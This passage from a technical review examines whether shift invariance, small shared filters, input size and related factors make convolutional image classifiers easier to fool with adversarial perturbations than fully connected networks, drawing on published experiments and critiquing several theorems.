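The more invariant networks were less robust. All eight networks have the same number of weights, and none has small filters, so neither size nor locality can explain the trend. This is good evidence that weight sharing and averaging can reduce robustness by themselves, at least on MNIST. However, averaging over several hundred positions instead of one may change the scale of the scores, and Croce and Hein showed that large scores alone can make a network look robust to PGD. An attack that does not depend on the scale would show whether scale explains the difference.

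On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under PGD attacks, again especially at large ε. Singla and colleagues connect this with the ResNets' approximate shift invariance. This is a conjecture, because the ResNets are also deeper and have shortcuts and normalization layers.

### Larger networks

On CIFAR-10, five ResNets had consistency scores above 75. AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, scored 34.8, and a three-layer fully connected network trained with Neyshabur's β-LASSO penalty scored 29.2. These two networks had lower clean accuracy than the ResNets, but their accuracy fell much more slowly as the attack grew stronger. AlexNet is convolutional too, so the difference here is between more and less shift-invariant networks.

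AlexNet also stood out on ImageNet, where it was the most robust convolutional network in the comparison and had a consistency score of 78.1, while the others all scored above 85. Normalization layers are another suspected cause of fragility, but AlexNet was also much more robust than VGG networks without these layers. However, AlexNet has fewer layers and is less accurate than the other networks, and a single outlier isn't enough to tell which of these differences explains its robustness.

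Vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches, were more robust than ResNets on ImageNet. They were also less shift-invariant, with consistency scores of 83.5 and 78.1 for the two transformers, against 87.2 and 88.3 for the two ResNets. Singla and colleagues conjecture that this lower shift invariance explains the transformers' greater robustness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also found transformers more robust, but attributes this to features with less fine detail.

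The advantage also depends on ε. Benz and colleagues used PGD to attack a large transformer and a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet alone. At ε = 0.3/255, the transformer misclassified 77.0% of images and the ResNet 86.3%. At 0.1/255, the transformer did worse, with 44.9% misclassified compared with 35.8% for the ResNet, because it already made more mistakes on unattacked images.

These networks are also only roughly invariant to shifts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that moving an image by one pixel can drastically change a modern convolutional network's output, mainly because of subsampling, where a layer keeps only every second position or so. The theorems cover exact invariance, and they don't imply that a partly invariant network must be partly fragile.

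### When invariance does no harm

Training a shift-invariant network is much like training a fully connected one on every shifted copy of each image. Extra training data usually helps, so Singla and colleagues used artificial data to study why these copies would make a network easier to fool. Each input had 2,000 values, and each class had n mutually orthogonal examples.

In one dataset the examples were random. The shifted copies of even one such example spread over all 2,000 dimensions. In the other, the examples were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, both of which are already in the class, so the copies add no new dimensions. The average ℓ2 change needed to fool each network was:

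| Examples and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The convolutional network was about three times easier to fool than the fully connected one on the random examples, but two to three times harder to fool on the waves. Shift invariance can therefore improve robustness when it suits the data. The waves also show how limited the linear theorem is. Each wave averages to zero over a full period, so average brightness cannot separate the classes, yet the convolutional network separated them more robustly than the fully connected one.

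These results could mean that invariance does harm by raising the dimension of the data or by narrowing the gap between the classes. A further dataset was meant to tell these explanations apart. In it, all examples in a class share a component of size p, which keeps the classes at least √2 × p apart however many examples there are. At p = 0, going from 50 to 200 examples lowered the fully connected network's adversarial distance from 0.106 to 0.060. At p = 0.3, the same increase lowered it only from 0.181 to 0.170. The gap therefore seems to matter more than the dimension. But this test involved only fully connected networks, so it remains a conjecture that invariance weakens convolutional networks on photographs by narrowing the gap.

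### Rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, changed a network's invariance through its training data instead of its architecture. They trained convolutional networks on randomly rotated or shifted images. As they widened the range of these movements, the networks' predictions became more stable under them but less stable under PGD attacks. The same happened in networks with rotation built in, whose layers apply each filter in several orientations. Adversarial training at larger ε also made networks less stable under rotations and shifts.

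Here are their results for one convolutional network, VGG16, on CIFAR-10. The rotations range over the full circle, and PGD has ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Rotated images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, with rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations first, then gradual | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

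Without adversarial training, neither network has any robustness at this ε, so the harm from rotations is visible only under weaker attacks. With adversarial training, rotations lowered robust accuracy by 12 percentage points and clean accuracy by 25. The network trained with rotations kept 60% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 56% for the one trained without them. Rotations therefore made the network slightly more robust by Kunhardt and colleagues' accuracy-normalized measure.

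The training procedure also caused part of the drop in robust accuracy. The network in the last row first trained on rotated images, then on rotations and attacks that both grew stronger in stages. It did better in all three columns than the network trained on both at full strength from the start, but its robust accuracy was still lower than that of the network trained without rotations.

Using a simple statistical model, Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off between robust accuracy and accuracy on shifted inputs. One strong feature matches the label with probability p, and many faint features are each weakly correlated with it. If p = 0.7 and robust accuracy is 80%, accuracy on randomly shifted inputs can be at most 47%. However, their proof gives the same limit for accuracy on unshifted inputs. The model therefore shows a general conflict between robustness and accuracy, not one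 specific to invariance.

In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found that building in rotation equivariance makes networks much less vulnerable to geometric attacks, which move the image. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) reports similar gains against adversarial shifts for a network that is invariant even to movements of a fraction of a pixel. An invariant network should resist these attacks, but that resistance does not carry over to attacks that change pixel values.

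### Evidence on the other side

No one appears to have published a failed replication of Singla and colleagues' experiments, but two later papers are hard to reconcile with a general rule that invariance harms robustness.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, modified convolutional networks to reduce aliasing, the distortion that arises when a layer discards positions without blurring first. A ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD rose from 11.7% to 61.7% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2 on the 0–255 scale, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.4%. Blurring of this kind also makes networks more shift invariant. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, it cut the rate at which shifts changed the answer by 22.3%. Together, these results suggest that shift invariance does not in itself make networks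 easier to fool.

The modifications may instead have helped because blurring removes much of a finely patterned attack before later layers process it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also changed the nonlinearity, and they did not measure consistency under shifts. So the result shows that a change meant to improve invariance can come with a large gain in robustness, but it does not refute the argument about invariance.

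Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, claim that building in symmetry makes networks more robust, the opposite of what Kamath's group claims. They added layers with built-in rotation and scale symmetry to convolutional networks and trained them without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD attack at ε = 0.01 rose from 2.5% to 29.6%. On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network with rotation symmetry built in throughout reached 52.4% at ε = 0.03, compared with 54.0% for an adversarially trained network.

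That last figure is suspiciously good, since the ordinarily trained VGG16 of Kamath and colleagues had 0.05% accuracy at almost the same ε. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy only under FGSM and PGD, so gradient masking could account for much of the difference. Their results are also inconsistent. The design with both rotation and scaling was the most robust on uncorrupted images, but on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images it averaged 3.0% at ε = 0.01, against 7.3% for the plain network. The theory doesn't establish robustness either, because it proves only that the gradient is equally large at an image and at its rotated copies, not that it is small.

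### Two conflicting rankings

Kunhardt and colleagues ranked a fully connected network below both LeNet and ResNet-50, while Singla and colleagues ranked fully connected networks above convolutional ones. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Kunhardt and colleagues | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | FGSM, one step | PGD, ten steps |
| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
| Measure | Average share of clean accuracy kept, ε from 0 to 0.3 | Accuracy at each ε |
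| Convolutional networks on MNIST | LeNet, ResNet-50 | One layer, exactly shift invariant |
| Fully connected networks | One hidden layer, 7,500 units | One to three hidden layers, 256 to 2,048 units |

Some of these differences cannot explain the conflict. The choice of norm cannot, because the fully connected networks of Singla and colleagues were more robust under both norms. Dividing by clean accuracy cannot explain it either. On MNIST, the clean accuracies are too close for it to matter, and on harder images it raises the score of the less accurate network, usually the fully connected one, which still came last. The range of ε would also favor the fully connected networks, because large values dominate the average and are where Singla and colleagues saw those networks do best.

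The attack is a better candidate. A single step can flatter a deep network, and the figures of Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba show it flattering a ResNet-50 in particular. These are their unmodified networks on CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 2 on the 0–255 scale:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 86.5% | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.6% | 51.8% | 11.7% |

The ResNet-50 is ahead by more than ten percentage points under FGSM and behind by almost nineteen under PGD. Replacing FGSM with PGD can therefore reverse a ranking that involves a ResNet-50, and this is the most likely reason for the disagreement on CIFAR-10. Both networks are convolutional, so the comparison does not show where a fully connected one would rank.

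The two studies' MNIST results may be compatible. LeNet ends in fully connected layers, which can preserve information about position, so it is probably much less shift invariant than a network that averages over the whole image. It could therefore be more robust than a fully connected network even if an exactly invariant network is less robust. Pogrebitskiy and Wyant's student project gives this some support, since its network with one hidden layer came last on MNIST even under PGD. The ResNet-50 fits less well. It averages over all positions at the end, so it should be more invariant than LeNet, yet it scored higher on MNIST. Either FGSM overstated its robustness there too, or something other than invariance made it more robust.

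Both explanations are still conjectures, since Kunhardt and colleagues tested their networks neither under PGD nor for consistency under shifts.

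## Are the two kinds of network fooled by different perturbations?

On photographs, adversarial perturbations for convolutional networks with small filters contain more fine, rapidly alternating patterns than those for fully connected networks. The cause seems to be the combination of small filters and weight sharing, since neither has the same effect alone. However, the theorem offered to explain this is wrong as stated. At the usual perturbation size, attacks still fooled both kinds of network almost every time.

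### Coarse and fine patterns

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up its large areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and make up sharp edges and fine texture. Each wave has a coefficient whose size gives the wave's strength.

A row of two pixels, a and b, has two such patterns. The coarse one is uniform brightness, with coefficient (a + b)/√2, and the fine one is the contrast between neighbours, with coefficient (a − b)/√2. The transform loses no information, and with this scaling the coefficients have the same ℓ2 norm as the pixels.

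Convolution multiplies each Fourier coefficient of the image by the matching coefficient of the filter, so it strengthens or weakens each wave separately. A filter with weights (1, 1) adds neighbouring pixels, which preserves coarse patterns and cancels a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. A filter with weights (1, −1) does the reverse.

### What gradient descent favours in linear networks

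The exact theory covers networks without a nonlinearity, which compute a single linear score β·x regardless of depth. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared fully connected linear networks with convolutional ones. The convolutional networks share weights and have a fully connected last layer, but their filters are as wide as the image, so they have no locality. Both kinds can compute every linear function, so any difference between them comes from training.

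Many linear functions separate the same training examples. Gunasekar and colleagues show that gradient descent tends towards one that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, added over all layers. The cost of a function β in an L-layer network is

```
fully connected:            L × (ℓ2 norm of β)^(2/L)
full-width convolutional:   L × sum over frequencies of |coefficient of β|^(2/L)
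```

The two-layer convolutional case explains the second formula. At each frequency, the coefficient of β is the product of a coefficient u from the filter and a coefficient v from the output layer. For a product of size b, u² + v² is smallest when both factors have size √b, which gives 2b. Summed over all frequencies, this minimum is twice the sum of the absolute coefficients of β. A penalty of this kind pushes many coefficients to zero, like the ℓ1 penalty on weights that Neyshabur used to learn local filters.

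One function uses a single frequency, with coefficient 1, and another uses four, each with coefficient ½. Their ℓ2 norms are equal, so a fully connected network of any depth is not biased towards either. In a two-layer convolutional network, the penalty on the four-frequency function is twice that on the single-frequency one, and in a four-layer network it is 2.8 times as large. Convolutional networks are therefore biased towards functions that use few frequencies, and the bias grows with depth.

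The theorems assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. For convolutional networks with more than two layers, the result guarantees only a stationary point of the cost, which may not be its minimum. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates how gradient descent takes fully connected and convolutional networks along different paths even when they start at the same linear function.

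### What each solution resists

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, restated these results in terms of attacks. An attack of size ε can shift a linear score by at most ε times a norm of the weights, and the norm depends on how the attack is measured. It is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the absolute Fourier coefficients of β for an attack that may change every Fourier coefficient by up to ε. Whichever norm training makes small, the network resists the matching attack on the training images as well as any linear classifier could.

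A fully connected linear network is thus as robust as possible to ℓ2 perturbations, while a two-layer convolutional linear network is as robust as possible to perturbations bounded at every frequency.

In a simple example, the only training image has two pixels, with values 4.95 and 0.71. Its coarse coefficient is 4 and its fine coefficient is 3. The classifier has no constant term and must give the image a score of at least 1.

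The fully connected network puts weights of 0.16 and 0.12 on the two coefficients, since 0.16 × 4 + 0.12 × 3 = 1. The convolutional network uses only the stronger pattern, with weights of 0.25 and 0. An attacker has to lower the score by 1, which requires a perturbation of the following size:

| Limit on the attack | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Largest change at any frequency | 3.57 | 4.00 |
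| Largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞) | 4.42 | 2.83 |

Each network is more robust than the other under its own measure. The theorems do not cover the norm in the last row, although most experiments use it, including that of Kunhardt and colleagues. Under that norm, a classifier that used only the brighter pixel would be more robust than both networks, at 4.95. Faghri and colleagues show that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, finds the linear classifier most robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

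The example also shows that preferring few frequencies differs from preferring high ones. If the image's coefficients were 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 3, the convolutional network would use only the fine pattern.

On artificial data, a two-layer linear convolutional network slowly approached the greatest possible robustness to frequency-bounded attacks. Faghri and colleagues also used these attacks on deep CIFAR-10 models. On a model with ordinary training, an attack with high frequencies succeeded with a limit of 8/255 per frequency, but an attack confined to low frequencies failed until they raised the limit to 50/255. The theorem does not predict this difference, because it treats all frequencies alike.

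### Small filters

Practical filters are much smaller than the image, and Gunasekar and colleagues warned that this could change the result. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out the smallest filter sizes for two-layer linear networks. With one-pixel filters, the smallest weight norm needed to represent β depends only on the ℓ2 norm of β, as in a fully connected network, and the preference for few frequencies disappears.

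With filters of two pixels, the cost of β is proportional to the square root of

```
sum over frequencies d of  |coefficient of β at d|² / (1 + α cos(2πd/D))
```

where D is the number of pixels and α is whatever number between −1 and 1 makes the sum smallest. If α is positive, coarse patterns are cheap and fine ones expensive, and if α is negative, the reverse holds. A positive α corresponds to a filter that averages neighbours and a negative α to one that takes their difference. For a single training example, Jagadeesan and colleagues note, the solution favours either low or high frequencies depending on the example. So in the cases with an exact answer, small filters have no fixed preference for fine patterns.

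Trained networks of the two kinds nevertheless differ in the perturbations that fool them. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, trained fully connected, full-width convolutional, small-filter convolutional and locally connected networks on CIFAR-10. Each network had one or three hidden layers, with or without a nonlinearity. They then attacked the networks with PGD and other methods, and computed the Fourier transforms of the perturbations.

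The results for the full-width networks matched the theory. Among linear networks with one hidden layer, the absolute Fourier coefficients of β summed to 1,598 for the full-width convolutional network and 2,232 for the fully connected one, although the two functions had nearly the same ℓ2 norm. With three hidden layers, the full-width sum fell to 1,418. The perturbations that fooled the full-width networks were also concentrated in fewer frequencies.

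The small-filter networks did not share this sparsity. With one hidden layer, their sum was 2,623, higher than the fully connected network's. Their perturbations had more energy (the sum of the squared coefficients) at high frequencies, especially in the deeper networks. Ortega Caro and colleagues also varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The share of β's energy at high frequencies rose as the filters got smaller.

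The link from the learned function to the perturbation is loose. The rank correlation between the spectrum of β and the spectrum of the attack was only between 0.24 and 0.50. (For networks with a nonlinearity, Ortega Caro and colleagues used the gradient in place of β.)

### A signal hidden in the images

A more direct test planted a shortcut in the photographs. For each class, Ortega Caro and colleagues drew a random pattern confined to low, medium or high frequencies and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that learns to read the pattern can ignore the photograph. These are the test accuracies of linear networks with three hidden layers:

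| Network | Small filters | Shared weights | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | no | no | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolutional | no | yes | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | yes | no | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small-filter convolutional | yes | yes | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

All these kinds of linear network reach roughly 40% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the fully connected and full-width networks gained almost nothing from the high-frequency signal, while the locally connected one gained about 12 percentage points. Only the network with both small filters and shared weights used the signal almost perfectly.

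This is the best evidence that the combination matters. All four networks compute linear functions of the same pixels, so nonlinearity cannot be responsible. Depth also matters, since with one hidden layer the small-filter network reached only 53.6%, compared with 46.2% for the locally connected network.

However, the experiment measures what a network learns in a limited time. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained for at least 40 epochs and kept the most accurate version, so a fully connected network might learn the signal with more training. They also made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, because fine detail in photographs is weak. The columns therefore do not show which frequencies a given network learns more easily.

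The spectra of the attacks are consistent with the table's results on weight sharing. Perturbations against locally connected networks had less high-frequency energy than those against convolutional networks with filters of the same size, so small filters alone do not produce the full effect.

### When the images have little fine detail

On MNIST, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the spectra of attacks on the different networks. They attributed this to the digits, which consist mainly of coarse patterns. The high-frequency preference therefore can't explain why Kunhardt and colleagues and Singla and colleagues ranked the networks differently on MNIST.

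*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, adds Fashion-MNIST and images of house numbers. It measures the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. This frequency was higher for small-filter convolutional networks than for full-width or locally connected ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers, but the results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The abstract's claim that the effect holds "independently of the training dataset" is therefore too strong.

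Other recent work also suggests that reliance on high frequencies depends on the data. Kashyap (2026), in *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, removed the high frequencies from the internal features of networks that outline regions in medical images. The convolutional network's score for overlap with the correct region fell by 100% on one dataset and by 9.4% on another. Kashyap did not use adversarial attacks, but the result shows how much a single design's dependence on fine patterns can vary between datasets. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), attacks on an ordinarily trained ImageNet model relied less on high frequencies than attacks on its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

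### The theorem about small filters

Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the preference with the Fourier uncertainty principle, under which a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. A one-pixel filter, for example, responds equally to all frequencies. From this they derive a theorem. In the journal version, the theorem is that decreasing the size of each filter concentrates more of β's energy in high frequencies.

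A row of four pixels gives a counterexample. The filter (1, −1, 1, −1) has all its energy at the highest frequency. Shortening it to (1, −1, 0, 0) leaves half of its energy there and moves the other half to a lower frequency. Making a filter smaller spreads its energy over more frequencies, and whether the energy moves up or down depends on where it started.

The proof in the 2020 version has gaps at both of its main steps. For a single filter, it uses an inequality from *On uncertainty principles in the finite dimensional setting* (Ghobber and Jaming, 2009). For a given stretch of pixels and band of low frequencies, the share of the filter outside the stretch plus the share outside the band must be at least some constant. If the filter shrinks to fit inside the stretch, the share outside the band, which is its high-frequency share, must be at least that constant. But the high-frequency share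 may already have been well above this minimum, and it can fall as the filter shrinks.

For several layers, the sketch in the main text relies on the inequality

‖β̂‖<sub>2</sub> ≤ ‖ŵ<sub>1</sub>‖<sub>2</sub> × ‖ŵ<sub>2</sub>‖<sub>2</sub> × …

where the hats denote Fourier transforms and the w's are the filters. This limits the overall size of β and carries no information about which frequencies hold its energy. The appendix goes further and claims that the low-frequency share of β is at most the product of the filters' low-frequency shares. One-pixel filters contradict this. If the low band contains half of all frequencies, two such filters each have half their energy in it, so the claim allows their combination at most a quarter. But the combination is another one-pixel filter, and it has half.

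The proof also doesn't cover the output layer, whose weights can strengthen or weaken any frequency, or how gradient descent uses the training data. So the preference for fine patterns has been found in experiments but not proved.

The uncertainty principle may still be part of the explanation. A full-width filter can select a few useful coarse patterns in photographs and ignore everything else, while a three-pixel filter that responds to those patterns also responds to many others. But filters in a locally connected network have the same limit, and the preference is much weaker there. A complete explanation would have to include why sharing the filters matters, and nobody seems to have given one.

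### Less high-frequency bias, no less vulnerability

If small shared filters cause the preference for high-frequency perturbations, that preference should be weaker in networks without them. Ortega Caro and colleagues tested this with vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, attacks on transformers had more low-frequency energy than attacks on a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy. Attacks on transformers with smaller patches had higher frequencies.

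A transformer still applies the same weights to every patch in its first layer, so that layer is a kind of convolution. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, the attacks moved to even lower frequencies. They found the same order among networks trained on ImageNet, with the highest frequencies in attacks on purely convolutional networks, lower ones for hybrids and the lowest for transformers.

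PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 still fooled all 18 CIFAR-10 models, including the fully connected, locally connected and transformer ones, on between 99.7% and 100% of images. According to the abstract of the 2020 version, avoiding convolution reduces the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The journal version's abstract omits this remark, although it is probably the most important result for anyone hoping to gain robustness by changing the architecture.

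The models cannot be ranked by success rate because it was near 100% for all of them, though a smaller ε might have separated them. But the result shows that the type of pattern that fools a network and the size of the perturbation needed are separate. Training a ResNet-18 provides another example, since the perturbations that fooled it moved from low to high frequencies and also became smaller as it learned.

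### Can a change of frequency make a network robust?

Later work confirms that attacks on different architectures use different frequencies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks and then blurred the attacked images by removing all frequencies above a cutoff. With a low cutoff, convolutional networks classified attacked and clean images about equally well. As the cutoff rose, their accuracy on attacked images climbed to about 40% and then fell to zero. Vision transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones when the cutoff was at low and middle frequencies, and their accuracy on attacked images also ended at zero.

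Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can protect convolutional networks. Their experiment does not establish this, because the attacker computed the perturbations without the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could use the frequencies it lets through. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) shows that PGD was highly effective against models that process both images and text, whether it used only low frequencies, only high frequencies or all of them. Faghri and colleagues cite earlier work by Dong Yin and others, in which adversarial training made networks more robust to high-frequency perturbations but less robust to low-frequency ones.

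Robust networks often rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), adversarial fine-tuning turned the first convolutional layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into a filter that suppresses high frequencies. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that vision transformers are generally more robust than convolutional networks and links this to the transformers' use of low-frequency signals. But the survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that transformers are still as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as convolutional networks, and that early claims of greater robustness often rested on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

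A correlation of this kind does not show that changing the frequencies a network relies on would make it robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with convolutional networks made more robust by training them to match recordings of human brain activity. The more robust networks were more sensitive to low frequencies and to a middle band that people rely on to recognize objects. Across the networks, the correlation between robustness and sensitivity to the middle band was 0.98.

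They then trained new networks without brain recordings. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled every frequency outside a chosen band, so that only that band remained informative. This shifted which frequencies the networks relied on. But networks steered towards the middle band became less robust than ordinary ones, and stronger steering reduced their robustness further. Steering towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most, even though it changed the networks' reliance on frequencies far more than the brain recordings had.

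*The Shape of Events* (2026) also reports a gain in robustness for a convolutional network whose training gave it smoother first-layer filters, but only for perturbations of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Shao and colleagues suggest that the frequencies a robust network uses are mostly a by-product of how it separates the classes. If they are right, a fully connected network's weaker bias toward fine patterns is no reason to expect it to be harder to fool.

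## Do input size, depth, width and batch normalisation explain the difference?

Kunhardt and colleagues compared a fully connected network and a ResNet-50 that took images of the same size and had nearly the same number of weights. The networks differed in depth, in shortcuts and probably in batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output during training. Batch normalization has the most consistent effect of the three, making both kinds of network easier to fool. It therefore cannot explain why the ResNet-50 was harder to fool, though it may help explain why ResNets did worse than fully connected networks in the experiments of Singla and colleagues. The evidence on depth, width and shortcuts is mixed, and neither group's experiments separate the effects of all these factors from the effect of convolution.

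### Input size at random weights

Larger images give an attacker more values to change. Whether this makes a network easier to fool depends on how the size of the weights changes with the number of input values, d. Goodfellow and colleagues held the typical weight at a fixed size, so the effect of an ℓ∞ attack on a linear score grew in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that units with more inputs start training with smaller weights. For a linear score, the initial weights are usually random with mean zero and variance 1/d, which keeps the score about the same size for any d.

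A typical weight then has a size of about 0.8/√d. There are d of them, so an attack of size ε can move the score by about

0.8 × ε × √d

At ε = 8/255, this change in the score is 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and 9.7 for a 224×224 colour image. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the score itself is only about 0.5 in both cases.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that deep networks with random weights follow the same √d rule, whether their layers are fully connected or convolutional. The gradient of the output with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the paths that lead from that value to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along the way outputs zero. A unit with k inputs starts with weights of mean zero and variance 2/k, and its ReLU lets the signal through about half the time. Products of two different paths average to zero,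 so the expected square of the gradient is the sum over paths of

(1/k<sub>1</sub>) × (1/k<sub>2</sub>) × (1/k<sub>3</sub>) × …

with one factor for each unit on the path.

This product is also the probability of taking that path when walking backwards from the output and choosing one of each unit's inputs at random. Every walk ends at some pixel value, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. In a fully connected network, the walk is equally likely to end at any of the d values, so each has an expected squared gradient of 1/d. The same holds in a convolutional network, except near the border, where fewer patches cover each pixel. So, despite the convolutional network's small filters and shared weights, the gradient in both kinds of network has an ℓ2 norm of about 1, and its absolute entries add up to something of order √d.

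The theorem does not cover residual shortcuts, and average pooling is an exception to it. A unit that averages *a* values gives each a fixed weight of 1/*a*, which is smaller than a typical random weight, so it reduces the gradient's norm by a factor of √*a*. Three rounds of 2×2 average pooling would make the gradient eight times smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by training CIFAR-10 networks that shrank the image by average pooling, max pooling or skipping positions. All three designs had similar clean accuracy. Average pooling gave the most robust networks, although the gain was smaller than the theorem predicts.

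This result seems to conflict with the padding experiment of Singla and colleagues, in which averaging over more positions reduced robustness on MNIST. One possible reason is that the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues all ended in an average over the remaining positions, so although they shrank the image in different ways, they probably differed much less in shift invariance.

### Adversarial examples in untrained networks

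A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example lies nearby, because the gradient may change as soon as the attacker moves. A series of papers has closed this gap for untrained networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, considered fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most random weights, following the gradient from an input x reverses the sign of the output within an ℓ2 distance of about

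‖x‖/√d

apart from logarithmic factors. This distance is the typical size of a single pixel value (its root mean square). If that is 0.5, the attacker needs an ℓ2 change of about 0.5, whatever the size of the image.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that layers narrow, for networks with one hidden layer. The input is scaled to length √d, so the output and the gradient both have a size of about 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. The network is therefore almost linear around x, and one step of constant length along the gradient changes the sign of the output. For ReLU networks, a direction that does not depend on x would also work. Bubeck and colleagues see this as confirming Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples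 exist because networks are too linear.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of fully connected layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. The distance to an adversarial example is again of order ‖x‖/√d, with a constant that grows with depth. The paper also shows that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows like a power of d computes an almost constant function and so has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) allows other nonlinearities and drops the condition on width.

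Daniely and Schacham conjectured that convolutional networks behave the same way. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves a version of this, but the distance within which it guarantees an adversarial example can be much larger. That distance is of order ‖x‖/√c, where c is the number of channels at each position, not the number of values in the image. For a typical input, it is shorter by a further factor of up to √c. The proof rotates the c channel values at every position in the same way. A random filter is equally likely to be any rotated version of itself, so the network's output has the same distribution for every rotated image. Most of these images lie close to others for which the output has the opposite sign.

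For photographs, the difference between c and d is decisive. One of Daniely's theorems covers networks with nonlinearities such as arctan, for which σ(−x) = −σ(x). If the first layer is fully connected and the image has 3,072 values, an adversarial example lies within 18% of the image's length with a probability of at least 91%. A convolutional first layer has only three input channels for a colour image. The theorem requires an even number of channels, but putting three into the formula gives a distance of at least 5.8 times the image's length. Replacing the image x with −x already reverses the output's sign, with a change of only twice the image's length, so for convolutional first layers the theorem is informative only when the input has many channels.

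*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) also proves a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For infinitely wide random networks with any combination of fully connected layers, convolutional layers, shortcuts and pooling, this distance is, with high probability, at least of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proved upper and lower limits therefore nearly agree for untrained fully connected networks. For convolutional networks on photographs, only the lower limit is proved, although the gradient calculation and the experiments of De Palma and colleagues suggest the same scaling.

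The lower limit does depend on the architecture in one way. It contains the factor

√(positions before the final flattening / positions in the input)

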